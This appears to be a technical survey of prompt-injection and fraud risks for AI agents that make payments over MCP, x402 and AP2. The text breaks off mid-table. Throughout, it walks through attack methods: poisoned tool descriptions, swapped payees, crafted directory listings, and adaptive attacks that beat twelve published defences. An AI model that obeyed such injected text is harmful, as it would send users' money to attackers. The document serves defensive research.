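Pinning is a defence against rug pulls. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a short code, called a hash, from the tool's description and stores it. If the server later sends a different description, the hash no longer matches and the client can ask for approval again. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that MCP has no built-in way for a client to detect such a change. Servers can announce that their list of tools has changed, but a malicious server can leave out the announcement.

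Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. It also doesn't cover the tool's code, which is normally hidden from both the application and the model, according to *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025). A wallet server could keep its description unchanged and start sending money somewhere else. *ETDI* (2025) proposes verifying who published a tool as well as whether its definition has changed. This would make it harder to imitate a well-known wallet, but a verified publisher can still write a misleading description.

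Scanners check tool descriptions for suspicious text before the agent uses them. Ten days after its first disclosure, Invariant Labs released a scanner that searches descriptions for hidden instructions and references to other servers' tools. It also stores a hash of each tool to detect later changes. According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), the scanner retrieves descriptions only when the user runs it, so it could miss a change between scans.

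Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner from commonly recommended checks. It rejected only 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, and it also rejected 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Automated attacks are harder to catch. None of the five filters that Dai and colleagues tested reduced their attack's 95.32 per cent success rate. The attack's descriptions averaged 70 tokens and avoided the obvious commands that filters look for. In two settings, one detector flagged 1 per cent or less of Li and colleagues' descriptions, while a stronger one flagged 22 and 31 per cent.

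A malicious server might also avoid detection by giving the scanner a clean description. Under the current MCP specification, every request includes information about the client that sent it, which the server could use to tell a scanner from an agent.

### Treating descriptions as untrusted

Developers could treat tool descriptions as untrusted, as they already should with web pages. But a model can't ignore a description completely, because it needs the text to choose a tool and fill in the arguments. Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker against StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions in data, and neither stopped the attack. One version succeeded 99.71 per cent of the time against StruQ.

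*TRUSTDESC* proposes ignoring the developer's description and generating a new one from the tool's code. The new description would omit an exaggerated claim or a rule about someone else's wallet unless the code supported it. An attacker could still try to mislead the generator through comments and variable names, a threat *TRUSTDESC* considers. The method also needs access to the code, which the operator of a remote server may not provide.

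Another approach is to limit what an untrusted description can affect. Invariant Labs recommended stricter boundaries between servers. An application could keep the unknown currency converter out of any session that includes the wallet. The converter's description would then never be in the context when the model fills in a payee, but the agent also couldn't convert a price and pay it in the same session.

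The application can also check the final call before it runs. The MCP specification recommends showing tool inputs to the user before the call, which could reveal a changed payee no matter which tool description caused the change. This check is less useful for payments than for email, because users can usually recognise the right email recipient but can't tell whether an unfamiliar wallet address is correct.

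## May 2025 onward: price quotes in HTTP 402 responses

Coinbase released x402 in May 2025. The seller supplies the wallet address in each x402 price quote, so unfamiliar addresses are a constant problem. Like a tool description, a quote is text from someone who may want the user's money, but most of it is meant for the payment client, not the model.

### One payment, message by message

Take the one-cent weather forecast again, bought under version 2 of the standard.

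1. The payment client sends an ordinary web request for the forecast.
2. The server responds with status 402 and a quote. The quote can contain several offers, such as the same price on two different blockchains.
3. The client picks an offer that it is able to pay.
4. It copies the payee and the amount from that offer into an authorisation, adds a time window and a random number, and signs it with the wallet's key.
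5. It repeats the request and attaches the signed authorisation and a copy of the offer it accepted.
6. The server passes these to its facilitator, which verifies the payment and then settles it by submitting the transfer to the blockchain.
7. The server returns the forecast and a record of the settlement.

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some servers release the goods after verification, while others wait for settlement. A settled payment is effectively irreversible because x402 has no equivalent to card chargebacks. Any check that protects the buyer's money must therefore happen before the client sends its signature.

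Versions 1 and 2 of x402 put the quote in different parts of the response. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes the version 1 quote as JSON, a structured text format, in the body. The launch post for version 2 announced that all payment data would move into headers, the labelled lines that come before the body. PayAI, which runs a facilitator, documents the new header as PAYMENT-REQUIRED, with the JSON encoded in Base64. The core specification for version 2 leaves the quote's placement to separate documents on each means of transport.

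| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Response body | PAYMENT-REQUIRED header |
| Signed payment | X-PAYMENT header | PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header |
| Settlement record | X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE header | PAYMENT-RESPONSE header |
| Name of the price field | maxAmountRequired | amount |
| Item's address and description | Inside every offer | Once, outside the offers |

The sample client in x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* still reads the payment terms from the body, although version 2 puts them in the header. This change matters for prompt injection because it leaves the body free for other content, such as a web page. A program that shows the model the body of every failed request would show it that page, while the payment client would read the terms from the header.

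### The fields of a quote

*x402 Specification v2* gives a sample quote for some market data. Each field gives an attacker something different to change.

| Field | Contents | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| amount | Price in the token's smallest units | The user pays a different sum |
| asset | The token's contract address, or a currency code | The same number is worth a different sum |
| network | The blockchain or other payment network | The client pays elsewhere, or can't pay |
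| payTo | The recipient's wallet address, or a role such as "merchant" | Someone else gets the money |
| resource: url | Web address of the item | The quote appears to be for another item |
| resource: description | Optional free text about the item | A model that reads it may act differently |
| error | Optional free text on why payment is required | A model that reads it may act differently |
| maxTimeoutSeconds | Time allowed for the payment | The buyer has less time to check, or the signature stays valid for longer |

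The quote may also contain details specific to the payment method, and data for optional extensions. Its expiry is given as a duration, which is 60 seconds in the sample. The sample signature is valid for 65 seconds. These limits give a person little time to investigate an unknown wallet.

A price quote can cause a wrong payment in two ways. The payment client may sign whatever the structured fields contain, with no model involved, or free text from the seller may enter the model's context and act as a prompt injection. Training a model to resist injections helps only with the free text.

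### Changing the amount

USDC has six decimals, so the price in dollars is the amount divided by 10<sup>6</sup>. A quote of 10,000 units is $0.01, and a quote of 10,000,000 units is $10. Both are valid whole numbers, so a format check would accept either.

The sample quote doesn't include the token's number of decimals, so the client has to know it already. The seller also fills in the token field. If a token worth one dollar had only two decimals, 10,000 units would be $100. The sample does include the name "USDC", but the seller writes that too, and the contract address determines the token.

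The user in the weather example allowed up to five cents, or 50,000 units. A client that enforces this limit will refuse the ten-dollar quote but sign one for 50,000 units, five times the listed price. Some clients have shipped without a spending limit and would sign both.

Under the specification, the facilitator checks that a payment on an Ethereum-type network meets or exceeds the price, and that a payment on Solana, another blockchain, equals it. An intermediary that raised the amount and changed nothing else might therefore get an overpayment through on Ethereum-type networks, although the extra money would go to the seller.

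Honest prices also change, which makes it harder to detect overcharging by comparing a quote with the seller's listed price. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) simulated payment sessions using production statistics. In their honest traffic, 14.6 per cent of purchases cost over 15 per cent more than the quoted price, and a few cost about twice as much. They set their detectors to flag no more than a tenth of honest sessions. The detectors flagged 3 per cent of sessions in which a genuine seller overcharged by 15 to 70 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent of honest sessions. Each type of fraud had only about 30 sessions, so small differences are not meaningful, but the detectors were clearly ineffective against moderate overcharging.

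Some agents show the quote to the model before paying. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how well 12 models handle this by having them buy data over x402 from simulated sellers, using real USDC. When a seller quoted more than its listed price, the agents paid in 60 of 343 encounters (17.5 per cent). When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 (48.1 per cent).

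Results varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra fell for none of the 127 traps it encountered, while GPT-6 Luna failed 24 of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Each model attempted each task only once, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

A failure in this benchmark doesn't always mean a loss. In one task, a seller asked both Claude models to pay a second time for a company filing, at a tenth of a cent. Sonnet paid, while Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for one cent. Sonnet failed the task for paying twice, even though it spent less in total than Opus (1.3 cents compared with 2.2).

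Ordinary code is better suited to catching repeat charges because it can keep a list of what the agent has bought. Srivastava and Paul's detector for duplicate payments flagged all 28 sessions in which a seller profited from repeated charges, and 410 of 411 in which the agent paid twice by accident. The detector doesn't distinguish fraud from accident, but a buyer would want to stop both.

### Changing the payee

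Suppose a proxy between the agent and the weather service replaces the service's wallet address with its own. The payment client could compare the new address with the one it paid last time, or with the payee listed for the service in an x402 directory. Either comparison works if the seller always uses the same wallet.

Version 2 makes that assumption unsafe. InfoQ (2026) reports that version 2 lets a server route each payment to a specific address or role, or use a callback to determine the recipient. A marketplace could use this to pay a different supplier for every sale. Address changes would then be normal, and a client that raised an alarm at each one would mostly flag honest sales.

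Srivastava and Paul's results fit this. Their detectors flagged 6 per cent of the sessions with a substituted payee, about the same rate as for honest sessions. They note that the substitution never reaches the model's reasoning, so a tool that inspects the reasoning cannot detect it. They tested one set of detectors on simulated traffic, and a client that dealt only with a few fixed wallets could do much better.

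The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's production data was $0.007, so having a person check each payee is too expensive. A one-dollar review would cost about 143 times as much as the median payment. They estimate that reviewing flagged payments starts to make sense when the median payment is around five cents.

Halborn, a security company, recommends encrypted connections and integrity checks to stop tampering in transit, as well as allow-lists, which are fixed lists of the only payees a client may pay. An allow-list of wallet addresses would block the proxy's substitution, but it would also block a legitimate seller that uses a new address for every sale, unless the client could recognise the seller another way.

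### What signed offers could prove

An optional x402 extension lets the server sign each offer in its quote. The signature covers the item's web address, the network, the amount, the payee and an expiry time, which defaults to five minutes. If a proxy changes the payee in a signed offer, the signature no longer matches. The server can publish its public key in a file on its own domain. The client then checks the seller's domain rather than the wallet address, so the address can change with every sale.

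A quote with signed offers contains the terms twice, once in the signed offers in its extensions and once in the ordinary unsigned offers. The client has to pay according to the signed copy, because verifying it and then paying according to the unsigned one would gain nothing. The client also has to refuse quotes without signed offers, since an intermediary could have deleted them.

The client also has to confirm that the seller's domain lists the signing key. In one of the two signature formats, the client recovers the signer's address from the signature itself, so an intermediary could alter the terms and sign them with its own key, and the signature would be valid. The documentation doesn't list the token among the signed fields, so a client following it should check separately that the token is the one it expects.

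Fireblocks, a wallet company, documents a similar check in which the facilitator signs the list of offers. The signature deliberately does not cover the item's web address, the error text or the extensions. A client could detect a changed payee or amount, but someone could still add an injection to the error text without invalidating the signature. Clients can also run the check in a mode that only warns when the signature is missing or wrong.

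A valid signature on an offer proves that the holder of a particular key offered those terms. It can't prove that the price is fair, that the item matches the user's request or that the model picked the right seller.

The extension also provides signed receipts, which x402 describes as proof of delivery. A receipt contains the item's web address, the payer, the network, the time and, optionally, the transaction ID. It doesn't include the price or a hash of the delivered data, so a seller could issue the same receipt whether it returned tomorrow's forecast or last week's weather. The buyer could still use the signed offer as evidence in a dispute over price if there were someone to settle it.

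### Free text that reaches the model

The specification labels the description and error fields as human-readable, and *Hardening x402* notes that the protocol does not restrict what the metadata fields contain. A dishonest weather service could use the description to claim that the last payment failed and that the agent must now pay a different address.

The claim does nothing unless the model reads it. With a payment client that handles 402 responses automatically, the model normally sees only the forecast. The claim reaches the model if the developer shows the model the whole quote for approval, or if a payment fails and the program returns the server's error message.

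The quote's description can also reach the model when an agent pays for a tool over MCP. x402's *MCP Transport v2* puts the quote in the data field of a protocol error. According to the readme of x402's MCP package, which Socket reproduces, MCP's own software turns such errors into tool results and loses that field, so the package puts the quote in the content of the tool result instead. Coinbase documents the same arrangement for sellers. A client that supports x402 should intercept the result, pay and retry, but other clients may pass it to the model as an ordinary tool result, including the description.

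One way to avoid this is to handle payment before the request reaches the MCP server. *Who told the agent it could spend?* (Canton, 2026) proposes a gateway that sends the quote in an HTTP header. The agent hands the quote to its wallet, which checks the amount, the recipient and the spending policy before signing. In Canton's example, the agent calls a tool that pays a supplier's invoice. The quote covers only the fee for using the tool, which then pays the invoice under payment authority the agent already has. Checking the fee would not reveal that the invoice was inflated or that the model had given the wrong invoice number.

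Halborn warns that prompt injection could lead an agent to pay an attacker's wallet or respond to a fraudulent payment request. It bases this on the protocol's design and reports no experiment. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, injected text in tool results did make agents send money. This supports the warning indirectly, because a price quote that arrives as a tool result reaches the model by the same route. But the success rates may differ for price quotes, since MCPTox found that attacks written for tool results hardly worked once moved to tool descriptions.

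Halborn advises developers to validate every 402 response before an agent processes it. Amounts and addresses are much easier to validate than free text, such as the description and error text. The payment client can sign without either of these, so a developer can show the model only the parsed price, token and payee. The drawback is a less helpful explanation when a payment fails.

The paid reply can't be withheld in this way, because the user wants the agent to read it. It can also be much longer than a description. AgentDojo's results apply more directly to the reply, because a forecast is an ordinary tool result once it arrives.

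### Fake sellers in a directory

An agent must find a seller before it can receive a quote. x402 supports directories, known as Bazaars, where sellers list their services with prices and descriptions. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, tested whether a dishonest seller could attract agents through its listing alone.

They simulated such a directory using a public catalogue of x402 services. A search program matched each query against the services' names, descriptions and tags, using a trust score to break ties. It gave the model a shortlist of ten, from which the model chose one. The researchers wrote 15 queries for each of 12 categories, such as weather, document processing and cryptocurrency data, and ran them on MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

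In one experiment, researchers added one server to each category, with a name and description written to make it look more relevant than its competitors. MiniMax-M2.7 chose it in 71.8 per cent of its decisions, GPT-5.3 in 69.4 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 in 68.8 per cent. In another, they added one, three or five fake servers with realistic details and separate domains, all belonging to the same attacker. Averaged over the three models, agents chose one of the attacker's servers 27.5 per cent of the time when there was one and 60.2 per cent when there were five.

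The crafted listing is the more worrying result. If the attacker owns five of the ten services on a shortlist, an agent choosing at random would pick one of them half the time, so 60.2 per cent is only modestly above chance. It would pick any single service 10 per cent of the time. Agents chose a single fake server with ordinary details more often than that, and one with crafted text about seven times as often as chance would predict. This agrees with the earlier finding that models favour an MCP tool whose description praises it.

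Competition from genuine sellers greatly reduced the attacker's success. With five fake servers, the attacker won 93.3 per cent of the decisions about document services but at most 20 per cent of those about cryptocurrency data, where there were many more genuine sellers. Li and colleagues' April 2026 snapshot of the real directory held 13,760 listings from 420 domains, but one domain accounted for 77.5 per cent of the listings.

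The experiments measured only which server the model chose. No agent made a payment, and the search program only approximated a real one. Still, the attack costs almost nothing, since a seller can create listings without paying for any transaction. Every later step would also look correct, because the quote would be genuine, the payee would be the seller the agent had chosen, and a signed offer would verify. Li and colleagues recommend that directories check sellers' descriptions, make it harder to register under many names, and stop any one provider from filling the shortlist.

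### Flaws that mostly cheat the seller

Most other published flaws in x402 concern settlement and often harm the seller or the facilitator. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handle 99 per cent of x402 transactions, against eight security rules. Every facilitator broke at least one rule. The most common problems let buyers get goods without paying or made the facilitator pay excessive transaction fees.

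Li and colleagues sent one signed payment to a live test server 1,000 times at once. The server released the paid content 248 times and collected a single payment of a tenth of a cent. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* describes an attack in which a buyer pays for one item and uses the signature to collect another at the same price, because the signature doesn't cover the item. Neither attack requires a language model or takes money from the agent's user.

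Buyers can also pay without receiving the goods. Li and colleagues showed on a test network that anyone who sees a signed payment on its way to the server can submit it to the blockchain first. The money still goes to the right seller, but the authorisation works only once. The server's own attempt to settle therefore fails, and it returns another 402 response instead of the goods. An agent that treats this response as a new quote could pay a second time.

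## 2025: adaptive attackers defeat instruction-level defences

Until 2025, researchers had tested most defences against prompt injection only with fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

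### The twelve defences

Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model.

| Approach | Defences | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Marks the untrusted text, repeats the user's request after it, or adds a protective prompt found by automated search |
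| Training | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | Fine-tunes the model on examples of attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate model labels text as safe or unsafe |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Runs a hidden test that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate |

Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model doesn't return the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent pays the same account both when the user asks it to pay an invoice and when it only has to summarise the invoice, MELON would flag the payment as caused by the invoice itself.

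### Four ways to search for an attack

Each attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, and uses the best attempts to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

- **Gradients.** The researchers ran GCG, the token search that had often beaten StruQ, only against RPO. They found gradient methods unreliable for language models.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes an attack, sees the response and its score, and revises the attack over five rounds. Training then makes the successful strategies more likely.
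- **Search.** One language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries to the target.
- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls before revising their text.

The search attack used 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and office environments. The researchers left out the simulated bank because they considered it less realistic, so the results don't measure payments directly. The table compares the search attack with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack on two of the models.

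| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

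Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, from 5 per cent to 96 per cent. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, often by imitating a system message. They also bypassed Data Sentinel every time and succeeded in 98 per cent of cases against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers.

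On Llama, the search succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attacking model had not been told about the defence. The rate rose to 95 per cent when the model could read how MELON worked, because it then wrote instructions that applied only if the agent was not summarising.

Human competitors did even better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one competitor succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

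Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. Their GPT-5 Mini results fit this conclusion less well, because Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 75 to 47 per cent. But the attack search varied a lot between runs, and they ran it only once per scenario. They expected a larger budget to produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

### Why fixed tests had overstated protection

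The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer could not use it to test whether Spotlighting protected that model.

A defence can also score well on fixed tests by recognising familiar attacks, because developers often build or train it on known examples and then test it on similar ones. A real attacker can write something different. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a required step before the user's task. In the December invoice, the attacker could falsely claim that the supplier accepts payment only after a small verification transfer. Repeating the user's request to pay the bill would then give the model another reason to make the transfer.

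Filters had a similar problem. Many successful injections looked like routine office procedures, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also reject legitimate text. Protect AI's filter already cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 per cent. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks as part of a larger defence.

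They recommend that developers try as hard as possible to break their own defences, and that companies also hire human attackers and tell them how the defence works. Even if all these attacks fail, that doesn't prove nobody else will break the defence.

### Continued training

These results are stronger evidence against training on a fixed collection of attacks than against training that keeps generating new ones. Nasr and colleagues note that searching for new attacks during training made image classifiers meaningfully more robust, at least against the types of attack the researchers searched for.

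Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate injections and fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them. SecurityWeek reports that, in an email test, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5. But the search by Nasr and colleagues later beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 80 cases, with a median of 13 queries.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The rates below come from tests of Anthropic's Claude models. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models with strong attacks.

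| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

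The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports that success rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92 per cent. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 results from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. Those results varied greatly with the task, as the model resisted every attack while coding but often failed when it operated a graphical interface.

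The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. This could directly benefit a shopping agent that works through a browser. But the result covers Anthropic's own software and scenarios, and a merchant could try others.

OpenAI trains an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05 per cent for GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and 3.77 per cent for indirect attacks, the kind a seller can carry out. In October, OpenAI reported that direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded 0.01 per cent of the time and indirect attacks 2.87 per cent, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

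PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on that model.

The companies' tests differ too much to rank their models against each other. Still, Opus 5 let through fewer than half as many attacks as Opus 4.8 on the same type of test. Training is worth continuing, especially since it also protects agents whose developers have added no other defence.

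### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87 per cent, 24 independent attempts would give the attacker a slightly better than even chance.

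Real attempts are rarely independent. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, that would rise to 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. A likely reason is that some attacks and tasks are much easier than others. As an extreme example, if attacks always succeeded on one task in a hundred and never on the rest, the average success rate would be 1 per cent, and a hundred attempts at a randomly chosen task would still succeed only 1 per cent of the time.

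When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, the attacker did badly at first, then improved sharply after a few partial successes. Anyone judging the danger by its early attempts would have greatly underestimated it. An attacker can also practise on their own copy of an agent and send the victim only the finished text, so the victim may never see a failed attempt.

Each agent that reads a merchant's listing is another chance for an attack to succeed. If 1,000 agents read it and each has a 1 per cent chance of being misled, ten will be misled on average. But if the agents all use the same model, one effective wording could mislead many of them at once. Someone selling through a popular directory could make money from an attack whose success rate is low enough to look excellent in a system card.

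### Limiting what untrusted text can change

A different approach is to limit what an injection can do if it influences the model. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this with ordinary program code around two models. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe its parts in *CaMeLoT*. The planner is a model that sees the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. The quarantined reader, a model without tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the developer's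 rules and allows or blocks the call.

Because CaMeL needs no access to a model's internals, developers can use it with commercial models, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out.

### Paying an invoice through CaMeL

Take the December invoice again, with the added line that gives a new account number. The planner might write this program.

```
invoice = read_file("december-invoice.txt")
payee   = ask_reader("supplier's account number", invoice)
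amount  = ask_reader("total due", invoice)
send_money(payee, amount)
```

1. The planner finishes the program before anyone opens the invoice, so the added line can't influence it.
2. The interpreter reads the file and labels its text as untrusted.
3. The reader looks for the account number and the total. The added line may fool it into returning the attacker's account.
4. The interpreter gives both answers the untrusted label, because they came from the invoice.
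5. Before the transfer, the interpreter checks the rules for sending money.

If the added line asked for a second payment, nothing would happen, because the program contains only one. This protection comes from the fixed plan and needs no rule about payees. A changed account number is harder to stop, because the planned payment still goes through, but to the wrong account.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for this case, written in a formal logic:

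**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

Whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. With this rule, the interpreter blocks the payment to the attacker, but it would also block payment of the original invoice, because the supplier's real account number is also labelled untrusted.

The developer can fix this by having the program get the payee from somewhere other than the invoice. If the user has saved the supplier's account in an address book, the program can look it up by the name in the user's request. Text in the invoice then can't change the payee. The amount still has to come from the invoice, so the developer must relax the rule for amounts, perhaps by allowing any total below a limit set by the user.

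### Results and costs

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Nasr and colleagues did not test such designs because, in most of their scenarios, the plan did not depend on the injected text, so the attacks were bound to fail. They also warned that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

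Defences can also block legitimate payments. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension of it, CaMeLoT, on AgentDojo's tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Both systems blocked 6 of the 16 banking tasks and none of the 20 travel tasks. CaMeL completed only six of the banking tasks as intended. Rules against untrusted payees and amounts would produce this pattern, because tasks such as paying a bill from a file need values that the rules reject. CaMeL completed 49 of all 97 tasks, although some failures came from poor plans that a stronger model might have avoided.

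CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. If it finds a possible violation, it sends a description of the problem to the planner, which can rewrite the program. This could save money when an agent uses paid tools, because with CaMeL alone the agent might pay for several calls before CaMeL blocks the last one.

The fixed plan lowers task success even without rules about data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on professional tasks that a lead agent divides among specialised agents. Giving each agent its own CaMeL system, with no data rules, lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, so it needs a detailed description of their format in advance. Better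 models seem to handle this more easily.

The same researchers showed how protection can fail when agents pass text to each other. One agent might read an invoice safely, then put its contents into a message to a payment agent. The payment agent's planner treats that message as its user's request, so an instruction from the invoice can change the plan. In a demonstration, an injection stored in a database travelled this way and made a messaging agent send applicants' details to an outside address, even though every agent was using CaMeL.

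Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values separately, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. They tested it on AgentDojo's attacks, adapted for teams of agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with a separate CaMeL system for each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that an adaptive attacker might do better.

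### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is one of several designs that restrict an agent once it has read untrusted text. In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six of them in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The most restrictive lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. Such an agent could pay the user's regular electricity bill, but it couldn't compare offers from different sellers.

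In another pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as a number. If an agent compared twenty offers this way, a hostile listing could misstate its own price but couldn't change how the agent reads the other nineteen.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a simpler test that developers can apply to a whole agent. Until models can reliably detect injections, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

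- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have a human supervisor or some other reliable check. A payment agent normally has all three, because it reads a seller's quote, has access to a wallet and sends money. Without the ability to send money, it could only prepare payments for a person to approve. Human approval is reasonable for a monthly invoice but too expensive for a typical x402 payment of less than a cent.

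### When the seller is the only source

The address book worked for the invoice because it gave the agent a trusted record of the payee. But in the one-cent weather purchase, the agent may never have dealt with the seller. CaMeL would label the wallet address and price in the seller's quote as untrusted, so a strict rule would block every purchase of this kind, including those from honest sellers.

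A developer could write a more permissive rule that accepts a payee and a price only if they come from the quote of the service the agent chose. This would stop a competitor's web page from inserting its own wallet address. A second rule could enforce the user's five-cent limit. But if the service quotes four cents for a one-cent forecast, the payment satisfies both rules. The labels record where a value came from, which doesn't establish whether the price is fair or whether the wallet belongs to the business the user had in mind.

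The agent also has to choose the service. CaMeL's planner can't read the listings, so the quarantined reader has to compare them, using whatever text the sellers have written. A listing that falsely claims to be the only service with hourly forecasts for New York could win the sale without containing any instructions. The program would then run as planned and pay that seller.

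## September 2025 to August 2026: signed purchase mandates and merchant text

CaMeL enforces its rules inside one developer's program, so the companies that handle the payment can't see whether the agent followed them. AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents, moves some of the checking to those companies. The user signs a mandate recording what they authorised, and the merchant and payment companies compare the purchase with it before the payment is made.

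### From version 0.1 to version 0.2

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025. Version 0.1 mainly covered card payments made while the user was present. The user signed a Cart Mandate containing the exact products, price and payment method. AP2 also described an Intent Mandate for purchases made while the user was absent, which combined details such as product categories with the agent's plain-language description of the user's request. Google left full support for these purchases to later versions.

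Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) followed in April 2026. It lets an agent buy items such as limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets authentication standards, announced that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would use AP2 as a starting point for payment standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

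Google's view of prompt injection also changed. AP2's *Privacy and Security* page, from the version 0.1 period, discusses risks such as the user's absence and the need to trust an agent, but does not mention prompt injection. The version 0.2 security document treats it as unavoidable.

### Buying shoes with the user present

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles.

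| Role | Job | Can it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the cart and completes the purchase | Yes, normally |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the mandates and obtains consent | No |
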